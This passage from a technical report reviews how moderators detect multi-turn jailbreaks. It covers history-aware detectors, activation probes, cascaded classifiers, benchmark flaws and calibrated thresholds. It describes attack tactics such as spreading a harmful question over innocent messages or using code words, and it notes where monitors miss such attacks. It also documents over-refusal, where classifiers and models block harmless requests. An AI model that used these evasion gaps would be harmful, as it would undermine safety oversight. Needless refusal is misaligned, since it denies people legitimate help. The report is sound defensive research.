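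Encoding the messages separately avoids most of the comparisons. For 24 messages of 256 tokens, the first stage makes 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million, comparisons per layer instead of 37.7 million. The second stage, which compares the messages, adds only about 150,000 per layer, mostly between the summaries and the tokens. When Hu and colleagues replaced this stage with a plain average of the summaries, the detection rate fell from 92.1% to 75.6%.

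Since each message is encoded independently of the others, a system could save the encodings and encode only what is new at each turn. But each token's vector has 768 numbers, so a full conversation has about 4.7 million. At two bytes per number, these would take up roughly 9 megabytes, compared with about 25 kilobytes for the text. An operator with millions of open conversations might prefer to encode the messages again at each turn.

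The detector cuts off each message after 256 tokens, or about 200 words, and keeps only the latest 24 messages. Hu and colleagues count the user's message and the model's reply separately, so 24 messages are only 12 turns as this report counts them. The detector decides before the model's newest response, so an operator would still need a separate check on the output.

### Asking a language model about the history

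*THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) needs no training data. It prompts an ordinary language model to do three jobs.

At each turn, the model first rates the new request from 1 to 5. It also judges whether the conversation so far is safe or unsafe, looking for role-play set-ups, increasingly sensitive topics and steps that lead towards a harmful goal. Finally, it can check whether a response could help someone do harm later, even if the response breaks no rule. To save time, it runs this last check only if the request got a medium rating, if the request got a high rating but the history looked safe, or if the conversation has reached a late stage.

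A formula then combines the results. If Rᵢ is the rating of the current request and H is a penalty that depends on the history and response checks from the previous turn, the score is

Fᵢ = Rᵢ + (1 − (Rᵢ − 1)/4) · H.

H is zero if both checks found nothing. The factor multiplying H falls from 1 to 0 as the rating rises from 1 to 5, so the history matters most when the current request looks innocent. For example, with an invented value of 2 for H, a request rated 1 scores 3, a request rated 3 scores 4, and a request rated 5 stays at 5. The system adds a further penalty if the score hasn't fallen over three turns. The model answers normally if the score is at most 2.0, answers under extra safety instructions if it is above 2.0 but at most 3.5, and refuses if it is higher.

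After one refusal, the system refuses every later request in the session without checking it. Dropping this rule raised the success rate of one automated attack from 1.6% to 5.2%, so the rule helps stop people from rewording a request until it works. But one mistaken refusal also ends a harmless session. Ma and colleagues intend the rule for settings where security matters most and concede that it may be too strict for general use.

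THRD is by far the slowest of these designs. On a single consumer GPU, the checks took about 15 seconds per turn with one model and 22 with another. Reading the history took 63% of that time with the first model and 78% with the second. The score uses the history and response checks from the previous turn, so an operator could in principle run both while the user reads the last answer. The user would then wait only the three to four seconds needed to rate the new request.

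A more basic limitation is that the response check runs after the user has received the response, so its result affects only later turns. It can interrupt a gradual attack, but it can't stop a harmful response from reaching the user.

### Judging a response in context

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers stop harmful answers while the model is writing them. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed. The classifiers discussed here cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

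The first version, which Anthropic presented in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for the prompt and another for the response. It increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%, even assuming that caching saved some of the work. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations.

Checking the prompt and the response separately let some attacks through. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers scattered pieces of a harmful question through a long, innocent-looking prompt, or got the model to answer in code words that only the prompt explained.

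The new version therefore uses an exchange classifier, which judges the response together with the conversation that led to it. It checks the prompt first, then examines the response a few tokens at a time as the model produces it, using caching to avoid reprocessing the prompt. In tests with human attackers, serious successful attacks fell from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts, but the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair because a bigger model now processed the responses.

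Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the cost in two steps. The first was a cascade, in which a cheap classifier checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. The cheap classifier cost about a third as much to run and passed on about 10% of the traffic. It can raise many false alarms, since a flag leads to a second check and not to a refusal. Together with newer models and better software, the cascade cut the cost of the exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4, though the newer second-stage classifier alone accounted for a factor of 3.

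The second step was to replace the lightweight classifier with a probe. While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula, here a weighted sum of the activations, that estimates whether the content is harmful. Because the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

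Probes are especially useful for following a conversation because the model has already processed it. The activations for the newest word depend on everything before it in the session, so a probe can use that history without processing the transcript again. It can't use anything outside the text the model received, such as last week's session. It also requires access to the model's internals, which developers who use a model through a company's API don't normally have.

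The probe's score varies sharply from token to token, so the system smooths it with a moving average that needs only one stored number. This average resembles the running score but has the opposite purpose, which is to keep one odd word from triggering a refusal. An average can't exceed its highest term, so it works poorly when many weak signals should add up.

In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The verdict on those exchanges combines both scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. This works better than using either score alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compare the versions as follows, using their own reconstruction of the 2025 system as the baseline.

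| System | Computing cost relative to the 2025 design | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The paper's main figure is a 40-fold saving over its own exchange classifier. Compared with the 2025 design, the saving is about 29-fold. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the added cost at roughly 1% of the cost of running the model. This is consistent with the 29-fold saving, since the 2025 design added 23.7% and 3.5% of that is about 0.8%.

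The size of the improvement in refusals is less clear because it depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the reconstructed 2025 system refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and from that baseline the drop is about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the exchange classifier or the cascade. The 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic in which Anthropic recorded what the system would have refused, and it includes any correct refusals. It is also a poor benchmark for general moderators because very few conversations come near the subject of weapons of mass destruction.

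Google has tried a similar cascade for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The system uses the probe's score to classify a request if the score is very low or very high, and sends the rest to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Google now uses such probes in its public products.

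However, probes that Google trained on short texts did badly on long ones, including long conversations, and training on long texts cost more than ten times as much. Averaging was again part of the problem, because a few harmful words hardly affect the average of a long text. Kramár and colleagues got better results on long texts by using the highest-scoring tokens instead. They say multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks remain only partly solved.

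### Running the checks on live traffic

*Undercurrent* (2026), a system for running probes on live traffic, supports both inline and asynchronous probes. An inline probe runs as part of generation and can stop a response before the next token, but it has to keep up with the model or the user waits. An asynchronous probe only records what happened, so it can run separately on copies of the activations, which it receives through a queue of limited size. If it falls behind, the system discards some of the data so that the response isn't delayed.

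Discarding data harms a stateful monitor more than a stateless one. Missing a turn leaves only that turn unexamined in a stateless check, but it makes a running score too low from then on, so a session that should have been flagged at turn 5 might not be flagged until turn 8, or at all. A stateful monitor must also receive data in the right order and keep simultaneous conversations apart, which *Undercurrent* lists among its design goals. Mixing up conversations could add one person's suspicious messages to someone else's score.

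## How much more does a moderator detect when it sees the history?

Researchers can measure the value of history by running one detector twice on the same conversations, once on each new message alone and once on all the user's messages so far. Few studies do this. In one of them, history more than halved the false alarms but only slightly raised detection. In another, history made detection worse on one model and hardly changed it on a second.

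### One detector, with and without history

Yan Qiu and Yuanyuan Li ran such a test in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (November 2026). Their detector converts a text into a vector and checks whether it is closer to typical harmful or typical harmless examples. They tried it on 896 conversations, 568 of them harmful.

| | Current message only | All user messages so far |
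|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.23% | 89.29% |
| Harmful conversations missed | 36 of 568 (6.34%) | 24 of 568 (4.23%) |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 168 of 328 (51.22%) | 72 of 328 (21.95%) |

When the moderator saw the history, its detection rate rose only from 93.7% to 95.8%. It made 108 fewer mistakes in total, including 96 fewer false alarms.

The drop in false alarms is also the more dependable result. Qiu and Li tested the detector at five stages of its final phase of training. History reduced false alarms at all five, but it reduced missed attacks at only three and increased them at the other two. The figures above come from the last stage, where accuracy with history was highest.

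Both columns use the any-turn rule, which counts a conversation as flagged if the detector flags it at any turn. The rule fits a moderator that can stop a session at any point, but each extra turn adds a chance of a false alarm. The dataset also has a version of each conversation that puts the whole request into one message. When the detector checked that message once, it flagged 11% of the harmless cases, half as many as when it checked the growing history turn by turn, but it missed 9.9% of attacks instead of 4.2%.

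The baseline, an ordinary classifier that used the same vectors, flagged every conversation with or without history. It therefore missed no harmful ones, and its accuracy of 63.39% equals the share of conversations that were harmful. The classifier did well on the single-message versions, where it missed 1.2% of attacks and flagged 10.7% of harmless cases. But Qiu and Li had chosen its threshold on those complete messages and kept it for partial conversations, and in every conversation at least one turn scored above it. At an earlier training stage the threshold happened to fit better, and history cut the classifier's false-positive rate from 80% to 30%.

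A false-positive rate of 22% is far too high for a moderator that blocks people, since it would stop more than one in five harmless conversations. But it isn't an estimate for ordinary traffic, because almost half of the harmless conversations in the test (160 of 328) contain harmful or toxic words used for an innocent purpose. All 72 false alarms with history came from this group, so its false-positive rate was 45% and the rate for the other harmless conversations was zero. Without history, the rates were 75% and 29% respectively. The designer of the war film poster would probably be in the first group.

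The dataset, from *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, is also narrow, because its attacks all replace words using a code and spread the instructions over several messages. A coded message can be meaningless without the one that explains the code, so history probably helps more here than it would with plain language. Qiu and Li also trained the detector on other conversations from the same dataset. When the detector was trained on different datasets instead, its AUROC on the single-message versions fell from 0.96 to between 0.72 and 0.83.

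### When more history makes detection worse

Sheta and colleagues (September 2026) got a different result with a detector called GradSafe. It adds a reply beginning with "Sure" to the user's text and computes the gradient, which describes how small changes to a language model's parameters would affect the chance of that reply. Harmful prompts tend to produce similar gradients, so GradSafe scores a text by how closely its gradient matches the average for known harmful prompts.

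Sheta and colleagues tested whether GradSafe, which was built for single prompts, still works in a conversation. They gave it either groups of one to seven consecutive user messages, keeping the highest score, or all the user's messages at once. The harmful conversations were the 537 human-written jailbreaks in MHJ. The harmless ones were 2,000 conversations of similar length from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use. The table gives the AUROC for two models.

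| User messages read together | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.561 |
| 2 | 0.787 | 0.564 |
| 3 | 0.761 | 0.573 |
| 7 | 0.736 | 0.555 |
| All | 0.738 | 0.591 |

On Llama, detection got steadily worse with more history, then levelled off. At a threshold that flags 10% of harmless conversations, GradSafe detected 51% of the attacks from single messages but only 32% from the full set of messages.

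On Qwen, the full set detected 9.7% of attacks at the same 10% false-positive rate, compared with 14.5% when using single messages. This is no better than flagging conversations at random. The full set had the highest AUROC, but its low detection rate makes that a poor reason to use it.

Sheta and colleagues think that harmless messages dilute the signal. If one message out of eight is suspicious, the other seven pull the combined gradient away from the harmful pattern. The Llama results fit this explanation well. In conversations with at least seven user messages, detection had an AUROC of 0.86 on single messages and 0.74 on the full set. Dilution doesn't explain the Qwen results, where detection worked about as well on longer groups of messages as on short ones.

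*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that models' internal representations of harmfulness shift during a conversation and often don't match those learned from single prompts. Harmful representations also become easier to separate from harmless ones later in the conversation, so a detector trained on conversations might benefit from history even if GradSafe doesn't. Sheta and colleagues tried a reference pattern built from multi-turn attacks, but the AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.75. They tested it on only 20 attacks and 20 harmless conversations, which is too few to be conclusive.

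These results are consistent with Qiu and Li's. Many MHJ attacks contain a message that looks suspicious on its own, while a coded attack may make sense only across several messages. The detectors also combine messages differently. History seems to help when a message's meaning depends on earlier messages and the detector has learned to use them. Pasting more text into a detector made for single prompts can make it perform worse.

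### A trained detector against general models

Hu and colleagues ran the largest test here, on 14,038 conversations, of which 5,856 are jailbreaks. Their detector, which encodes each message separately and then compares them, found 92.1% of the jailbreaks (missing about 460) and flagged 2.8% of the harmless conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the general-purpose models they tried, found 78.3% (missing about 1,270) and flagged 5.8%.

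Hu and colleagues summarise the results with F1, which combines precision P and the detection rate R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

"Stateless and Stateful Content Moderation for Iterative Generative AI" reports an F1 of 0.9394 for its detector and 0.8691 for Claude, a lead of 0.07. However, Claude's listed precision of 90.6% and detection rate of 78.3% give an F1 of 0.840. The listed false-positive rate is consistent with that precision and detection rate, so the mistake is probably in Claude's reported F1, and the real lead is about 0.10.

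Either way, the lead doesn't measure the value of history, because Hu and colleagues didn't run their detector without it. They compared a detector trained on 98,626 labelled conversations with general models that had no such training. They also don't describe the instructions they gave Claude, which can strongly affect how often a general model flags something.

The test also resembles the training data. About 55% of the test jailbreaks are synthetic, and they include three types that also appear in the training set: gradual escalation, a harmful message inserted late in an innocent conversation, and a final request to rewrite innocent material into something harmful. Hu and colleagues removed test conversations that shared an opening or ending with a training conversation, but that doesn't remove new examples of the same types.

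The results for Llama 3.3 70B are a closer test of whether history helps. When the model read only the last four messages, it found 36.2% of jailbreaks and flagged 3.4% of harmless conversations. Reading whole conversations made almost no difference, with 37.0% of jailbreaks found and 3.2% of harmless conversations flagged. This isn't a clean comparison either, because the whole-conversation version took a majority vote of three separate judgements. The voting rule mattered more than the extra messages. When one positive judgement out of the three was enough to flag a conversation, detection rose to 47.1% and false positives to 5.8%.

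The detector's false-positive rate could also be much higher than the overall figure for harmless conversations that look like attacks. About 70% of the harmless conversations come from two general collections, UltraChat and WildChat, and Hu and colleagues generated only 666 to resemble attacks in structure or length. The detector raised about 230 false alarms. If they all came from those 666 conversations, the false-positive rate for that group would be about 34%. There is no reason to assume anything so extreme, but the false alarms in Qiu and Li's test were concentrated among harmless conversations that looked like attacks.

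### How benchmarks mislead

A detector can also do well on a benchmark by picking up a difference unrelated to harm. The clearest case is CoSafe, where only the harmful sessions have more than one turn, so counting turns is enough for a perfect score. Mishra and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.9999 on it with their weighted sum of three signals.

They then replaced the one-turn sessions with 132 harmless three-turn conversations, the same length as the attacks. These came from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that ChatGPT users chose to share. The AUROC of the weighted sum fell to 0.083, far worse than guessing. The drift signal rises whenever the topic changes, and ordinary users often change the subject.

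Another flaw in CoSafe is that many of its one-turn sessions are direct harmful requests, which count as negatives because they don't escalate gradually. GPT-4o-mini, a small general model from OpenAI, got an AUROC of only 0.66 when given the full conversations, probably because it classified the direct requests as harmful too. On this benchmark, a model that classifies conversations by their content can do much worse than a counter.

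Harmless conversations that are too easy have a similar effect. Sheta and colleagues first tested GradSafe against 183 synthetic conversations about subjects such as cooking and travel, most of them only two turns long. With groups of three messages on Llama, the AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.76 on WildChat. The best threshold for the synthetic conversations flagged 8.7% of them but 90.9% of the WildChat conversations. A few WildChat conversations contain jailbreak templates or other adversarial text, but they can't explain such a large difference.

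Mishra and colleagues designed their own benchmark, CRA-Bench, to remove the length problem. Its first version has 1,200 sessions of eight user turns each. Half the sessions are harmful, with attacks that cover fragmentation, behavioural conditioning and aggregation leakage. Each type of attack has harmless "twins" on similar topics. For example, a harmless twin of a conditioning attack can have the same number of turns without pushing the model towards something it refused.

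The weighted sum had an AUROC of only 0.598 on CRA-Bench. At a threshold meant to detect 90% of attacks, it flagged 67% of the harmless sessions. CRA-Net, a small neural network, had an AUROC of 0.993 and flagged 0.8% of them. GPT-4o-mini made no mistakes when given the full transcripts.

However, Mishra and colleagues built the sessions from a small set of sentence templates, so CRA-Net might have learned the wording. To check, they had GPT-4o-mini write eight new versions of every template, then repeated the training and testing. CRA-Net's AUROC fell to 0.829 and its false-positive rate rose to 42.5%, while GPT-4o-mini again made no mistakes. A variant of CRA-Net trained to ignore differences between the types of attack kept its AUROC of 0.919 but still flagged 17.5% of the harmless sessions.

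CRA-Net also had trouble with attack types it hadn't seen. When Mishra and colleagues trained it on two of the original types and tested it on the third, its AUROC was 1.0 for conditioning, 0.447 for fragmentation and 0.0 for aggregation leakage. A score of 0.0 means every harmless session ranked above every harmful one. This points to a flaw in the benchmark as well as the detector. The harmless twins for aggregation leakage discuss famous people such as Marie Curie, while the attacks use fictional names. Software that recognises names therefore finds more sensitive "facts" in the harmless sessions, and a detector could separate the two groups perfectly just by learning which names are famous.

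### From synthetic attacks to human ones

To test whether CRA-Net works outside its own benchmark, Mishra and colleagues ran it on 750 gradual, human-written attacks from CoSafe and 222 harmless ShareGPT conversations, all with three user turns. They trained CRA-Net only on the reworded CRA-Bench. They also tested the smallest version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters. Both are existing moderation models that read the whole transcript, and neither was trained on CRA-Bench. The table shows the AUROC of each detector.

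| Detector | CRA-Bench, reworded | Human-written attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CRA-Net | 0.829 | 0.919 |
| CRA-Net variant | 0.919 | 0.929 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.996 | 0.695 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.992 | 0.997 |

The CRA-Bench figures for the two moderation models come from a larger version of the benchmark with five types of attack, so they aren't exactly comparable with the others in that column. The figures for human-written attacks all come from the same conversations.

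A specialised session detector can therefore beat only a weak transcript reader. Qwen3Guard has no special mechanism for tracking a session, yet it did better than CRA-Net. The two transcript readers differed more from each other than either did from CRA-Net, so the quality of the model reading the transcript seems to matter at least as much as the choice between the two designs. CRA-Net's main advantages are that it is tiny and gives a score at every turn.

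Llama Guard 3's results show that an operator can learn little about a detector from one benchmark. Its smallest version was almost perfect on synthetic attacks but mediocre on human-written ones. Sheta and colleagues gave a larger version only the users' messages from MHJ, and its AUROC was about 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. Llama Guard normally examines responses too, so that test left out much of its usual input.

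CRA-Net's AUROC of 0.919 also overstates how ready it is for use. At the threshold Mishra and colleagues had chosen on CRA-Bench, it detected only 20.7% of the human-written attacks while flagging 1.8% of the harmless conversations. To detect 90% of the attacks, an operator would have to lower the threshold and accept a false-positive rate of 16.2%. CRA-Net ranked the new conversations fairly well, but its scores were on a different scale from those on CRA-Bench.

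Mishra and colleagues also report two figures for Qwen3Guard that cannot both be correct, an AUROC of 0.997 and a false-positive rate of 100% at a detection rate of 90%. A detector that had to flag every harmless conversation to reach 90% detection could have an AUROC of at most 0.95. Qwen3Guard's lead therefore needs confirmation before an operator relies on it.

The harmful and harmless conversations in this test come from different collections and have the same length, but they don't share topics or writing styles. Some of the success of CRA-Net and Qwen3Guard may come from telling deliberate test attacks from everyday chats, which is easier than telling a harmful conversation about chemistry from a chemistry student's homework.

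### What a fair test needs

A fair test of whether history helps would run the same detector with and without it, on harmful and harmless conversations of the same length. It would include harmless twins and record how early the detector catches each attack. Qiu and Li ran one detector both ways but didn't report how early it caught the attacks. Sheta and colleagues also matched the lengths, but they didn't use twins. CRA-Bench has equal lengths, twins and timing, but Mishra and colleagues didn't run any detector on it both with and without history.

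The two versions of the detector also need separate thresholds, because scores tend to change when a detector reads more text. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, describe a way to set them. They start with n attacks and mark the last turn in each at which the conversation could safely stop. An attack counts as stopped in time if the detector ends the conversation no later than that turn. To stop a share γ of future attacks in time, they choose the least strict threshold that satisfies

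(attacks stopped in time) / n ≥ γ · (n + 1) / n.

With 99 attacks and a target of 90%, for example, the threshold must be set so that the detector stops at least 90 of the 99. Zhang and colleagues prove that the next attack then has at least a 90% chance of being stopped in time. The proof assumes that the new attack comes from the same mix as the 99, so it doesn't cover a new kind of attack. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, because a detector that ended every conversation immediately would satisfy it. It is useful for comparing detectors because, if the versions with and without history both have to stop 90% of attacks in time, the better one is whichever interrupts fewer harmless conversations.

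The harmless twins should differ from the attacks in purpose and in as little else as possible. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) uses 600 published attacks that approach a harmful goal through questions about a related person, organisation or event. It pairs them with harmless conversations about the same subject, so a detector can't succeed just by recognising sensitive topics. This also avoids the problem of comparing fictional targets with Marie Curie.

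An operator can often get earlier warnings by accepting more false alarms. On the original CRA-Bench, CRA-Net raised the alarm with an average of 1.8 of the eight turns left, and its variant did so with 3.7 turns left. But the variant also flagged 29% of harmless sessions, compared with 0.8% for CRA-Net. GPT-4o-mini scored each session only once, after reading all of it, so its perfect result doesn't show whether it would have caught an attack before the harmful answer. To find out, researchers would have to run it after every turn, which would also give it eight chances per session to raise a false alarm.

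## What happens to false alarms when history counts?

History can make a harmless request look safer or more suspicious. Suppose the poster designer asks for a deeper wound on the soldier's neck. A moderator that sees only this request may well block it, but nine earlier edits about a helmet, a film title and a release date give good reason to allow it. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, history cut one detector's false-positive rate from 51% to 22%. But those nine edits also contain a lot of violence, so a moderator that adds it all up might block a tenth request for a redder sky, which would have passed by itself.

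### Twenty chances to be wrong

As the earlier example of ten poster edits showed, false alarms add up over a session. With a false-positive rate of 1% per turn and independent mistakes, the chance of at least one false flag in 20 turns is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

To keep false alarms to 1% of sessions, the moderator could wrongly flag only about 0.05% of turns, which would require a much stricter threshold for flagging.

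But mistakes usually cluster, which lowers this figure and concentrates the false flags on certain users. If 5% of harmless sessions are about war films, and the moderator wrongly flags 20% of the turns in those sessions and none elsewhere, the average is still 1% per turn. Only 4.9% of harmless sessions now get a false flag, but that includes 99% of the war film sessions. An operator who looked only at the overall rate would think this was much better than 18%, even though the designer would find the product unusable.

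Transcript moderation adds to the clustering of false alarms. Over twenty turns, a stateless moderator checks twenty different texts, while a transcript moderator checks one growing text twenty times. A phrase that causes a false alarm at turn 3 is still in the transcript at turn 4 and can cause another.

### Most flags are false

In the earlier table of 10,000 sessions, 1% were harmful and precision was 29%. Precision falls further when harmful sessions are rarer. If 0.1% of one million sessions are harmful, a moderator that detects 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will flag 900 of the 1,000 harmful sessions and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 900/10,890, or about 8%.

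The 1% is a rate per session. If it were a rate per turn, and mistakes were independent over 20 turns, there would be about 182,000 false flags and precision would be roughly 0.5%.

At 8% precision, automatic blocking interrupts eleven harmless sessions for every harmful one it stops. Blocking makes sense only if a harmful session does at least eleven times as much damage as a wrongful interruption. Help with a biological weapon easily meets this condition, but a poster with too much blood on it probably doesn't.

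For most rules, it's better to use a flag to trigger a second check. Suppose that check confirms 90% of the correct flags and only 5% of the false ones. That leaves 810 harmful sessions and about 500 harmless ones, a precision of 62%, but it also misses another 90 harmful sessions. The second check can be slow and expensive because it sees only about 1% of the traffic. It could be a larger model or a person. At five minutes per flag, people would need about 900 hours to review them all. The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but a larger model that reads the same transcript may misunderstand the same sentence.

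### Which conversations set the threshold?

An operator who sets a detector's threshold using only test attacks can end up flagging most ordinary chats. Mishra and colleagues set thresholds for two versions of CRA-Net, their small neural network, so that each would detect 90% of the attacks in their synthetic benchmark. They then applied these thresholds to 1,000 ordinary ShareGPT chats. The standard version flagged 80% of the chats, and the variant trained to ignore differences between types of attack flagged all of them.

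Using the ordinary chats to choose the threshold fixed this. With a limit of 5% false positives, the standard version detected 64% of the synthetic attacks. The variant reportedly detected 100% with no false positives.

I would be careful with the second result.

Raising the variant's threshold from 0.476 to 0.492 cut its false positive rate from 100% to zero, so a small change in how people write could bring all the false positives back. Its reported detection rate also rose from 90% to 100%, but a higher threshold can't catch more attacks in the same sessions, so the 90% is probably the target and not a measurement. The ShareGPT sample leaves out chats with known unsafe keywords, so it probably contains few sessions like the designer's.

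### A threshold with a guarantee

Conf-Guard, which Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026, stops a chosen share γ of attacks in time, but the operator has to accept whatever false-positive rate results.

After each turn, the system computes a score from the conversation so far. Low scores mean danger, the reverse of the scores in earlier sections. The first time the score falls to a threshold λ or below, the system withholds the newest response and ends the conversation. Another version applies this test before the model answers, which avoids generating a response that would be withheld.

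To set λ, the operator reduces each of the n test attacks to one number, however many turns it has. The number is the lowest score up to the first response that the user shouldn't see, which is the smallest λ that would have stopped the attack in time. The operator sorts the n numbers from lowest to highest and uses the one in position (n + 1)γ, rounded up, as λ. In the earlier example of 99 attacks, that is the 90th.

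The guarantee assumes that a new attack comes from the same source as the other 99. Its number is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so the chance that it is no higher than the 90th-lowest of the original 99 is at least 90%. Statisticians call this method conformal calibration.

The argument holds even if the detector is inaccurate, the turns depend on each other, or attackers change their approach as the conversation develops. But the attacks must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and the new one could just as well have been among the 99. The operator must also choose the scoring method without using the calibration attacks. Even then, the 90% is an average over all the sets of attacks the operator might have collected, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that stops fewer than 90% of attacks.

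Harmless conversations get no such guarantee, and they fare worst when the operator has few attacks to calibrate on. With fewer than nine attacks and a γ of 90%, the only threshold that satisfies the rule is one that ends every conversation before the first response.

The false alarms therefore depend on the score. Zhang and colleagues combine an existing classifier's output with a measure of how unusual the newest turn is, namely its average distance from the five most similar turns in a collection of harmless conversations. Operators have plenty of harmless data for this, but the method could penalise people whose requests are merely odd.

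They tested the system on attacks written by language models, using 13 known strategies, and on human-written attacks from MHJ. The table shows the share of attacks that got through when each moderator ended 5% of harmless conversations. The model under attack had instructions to comply, so its own refusals have little effect on the results.

| Moderator | Human attacks | Attacks by Gemini | Attacks by GPT |
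|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, newest turn only | 68.5% | 47.6% | 28.4% |
| Llama Guard 3, with history | 69.7% | 73.1% | 59.1% |
| Best existing classifier | 56.2% | 13.0% | 3.8% |
| Conf-Guard | 47.2% | 12.5% | 3.4% |

Conf-Guard's lead is tiny on the automated attacks. On the human attacks it is nine percentage points, but the test had only 89 of them, so the difference is eight attacks. The guarantee at this setting was also weak, with a γ of just 44.5% for human attacks. To stop 90% of them, an operator would have to end many more harmless conversations, and even a 5% false alarm rate would mean about 50,000 interruptions in the million-session example.

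The two Llama Guard rows compare the same classifier with and without history at the same false-positive rate. With history, it did much worse on automated attacks and about the same on human ones. The extra text evidently raised the scores of harmless conversations too, or lowered those of attacks, so the threshold that left 95% of harmless users unflagged missed more attacks.

The harmless conversations written by models were probably too easy. Zhang and colleagues also tried GPT-4.1 as a moderator, and it ended none of these conversations, but it ended 13.5% of the real WildChat conversations in the human test.

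Conf-Guard needs fairly few attacks for calibration. In one test, 60 gave almost the same results as 416. New kinds of attack are a bigger problem. When Zhang and colleagues calibrated on ten strategies and tested on the other three, the guarantee usually but not always held, so an operator would have to keep collecting new attacks and recalibrating.

### When a false flag stays in the history

A stateful moderator can carry a mistake into later turns, whereas a stateless moderator's mistake affects only one request. The running score described earlier shrinks by a fifth at each turn, adds the new turn's score and triggers a block at 1.0. In a harmless session that scores 0.1 every turn, it settles at 0.5. If the moderator then misreads one turn and gives it 0.9, the running score jumps to 1.30 and falls to 1.14, 1.01 and 0.91 over the next three turns, so the moderator blocks the misread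 request and the two ordinary ones after it.

People who get a mistaken refusal often reword the request and try again, as attackers do. With the rates from the million-session example, one flag raises the chance that a session is harmful from 0.1% to 8%, and three independent flags would raise it to 99.9%. But flags on three versions of one misunderstood request aren't independent. If the moderator makes the same mistake every time, the second and third flags add no information and the chance is still 8%. A system that treats the flags as independent would estimate the chance at 99.9%, even though the user is probably innocent.

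The chatbot's own model can also react to an earlier refusal. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine models for mildly contentious opinions about institutions. Just after refusing an unrelated, more extreme request, five of the nine answered less often, by at least 11.8 percentage points, and two answered more often. The refusal may not be the whole cause, because all nine also answered less often after one harmless factual question.

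Asking for less after a refusal had equally mixed results. Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the modest requests when asked directly and 65.8% after refusing an exaggerated version. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. Jordan used only one type of request, so the sizes of these effects may not apply to others, but users can't count on a model being more likely to answer a modest request after refusing an exaggerated one.

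Refusing in the same words each time may make a false alarm worse. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that users respond to repeated identical refusals by escalating or leaving. Escalation is one sign stateful moderators look for, so a mistaken refusal can lead to behaviour that seems to justify it.

### Evidence of over-blocking

Few studies measure how often moderators block long, harmless conversations. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) comes closest, testing how often four language models refuse prompts in 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each. For three of the models, refusal rates over the 20 turns were similar to or slightly lower than in the paper's other tests with context. However, the models saw only the new prompt and at most their last four responses, so the test doesn't measure the effect of a longer history.

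There is better evidence that defences against multi-turn attacks cause refusals of single harmless prompts. *TRACE*, which trains a model to reason about where a conversation is going, compares several defences on prompts that look harmful but aren't. An undefended Llama model fully answered 93% of them. It answered 90% with a multi-turn version of Llama Guard 3 and 61% with repeated safety reminders. The model trained with TRACE stayed at about 93%, so a defence doesn't have to make a model less helpful.

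With a different training method, also called *TRACE*, blocking more attacks meant refusing many more safe prompts. At its weakest setting, 31.3% of multi-turn attacks succeeded and the model refused 12.2% of safe prompts. At its strongest setting, attack success fell by about eight points to 23.6%, but refusals of safe prompts rose by about 35 points to 47.5%.

Users' accounts show what such mistakes are like in practice. In *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (2025), 77% of the app reviews that mention filters express frustration with them, and 6% complain that filters block too little. People who don't notice a filter rarely mention it in a review, so these figures don't measure error rates. The Reddit posts that Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied include complaints about generic explanations and slow appeals. One user quoted in the University of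 Chicago's summary stopped using a tool for fear of "triggering arbitrary warnings".

### The case of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with classifiers that it knew would block many harmless requests. The model has the same underlying capabilities as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that its classifiers have a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that they block anyway to miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

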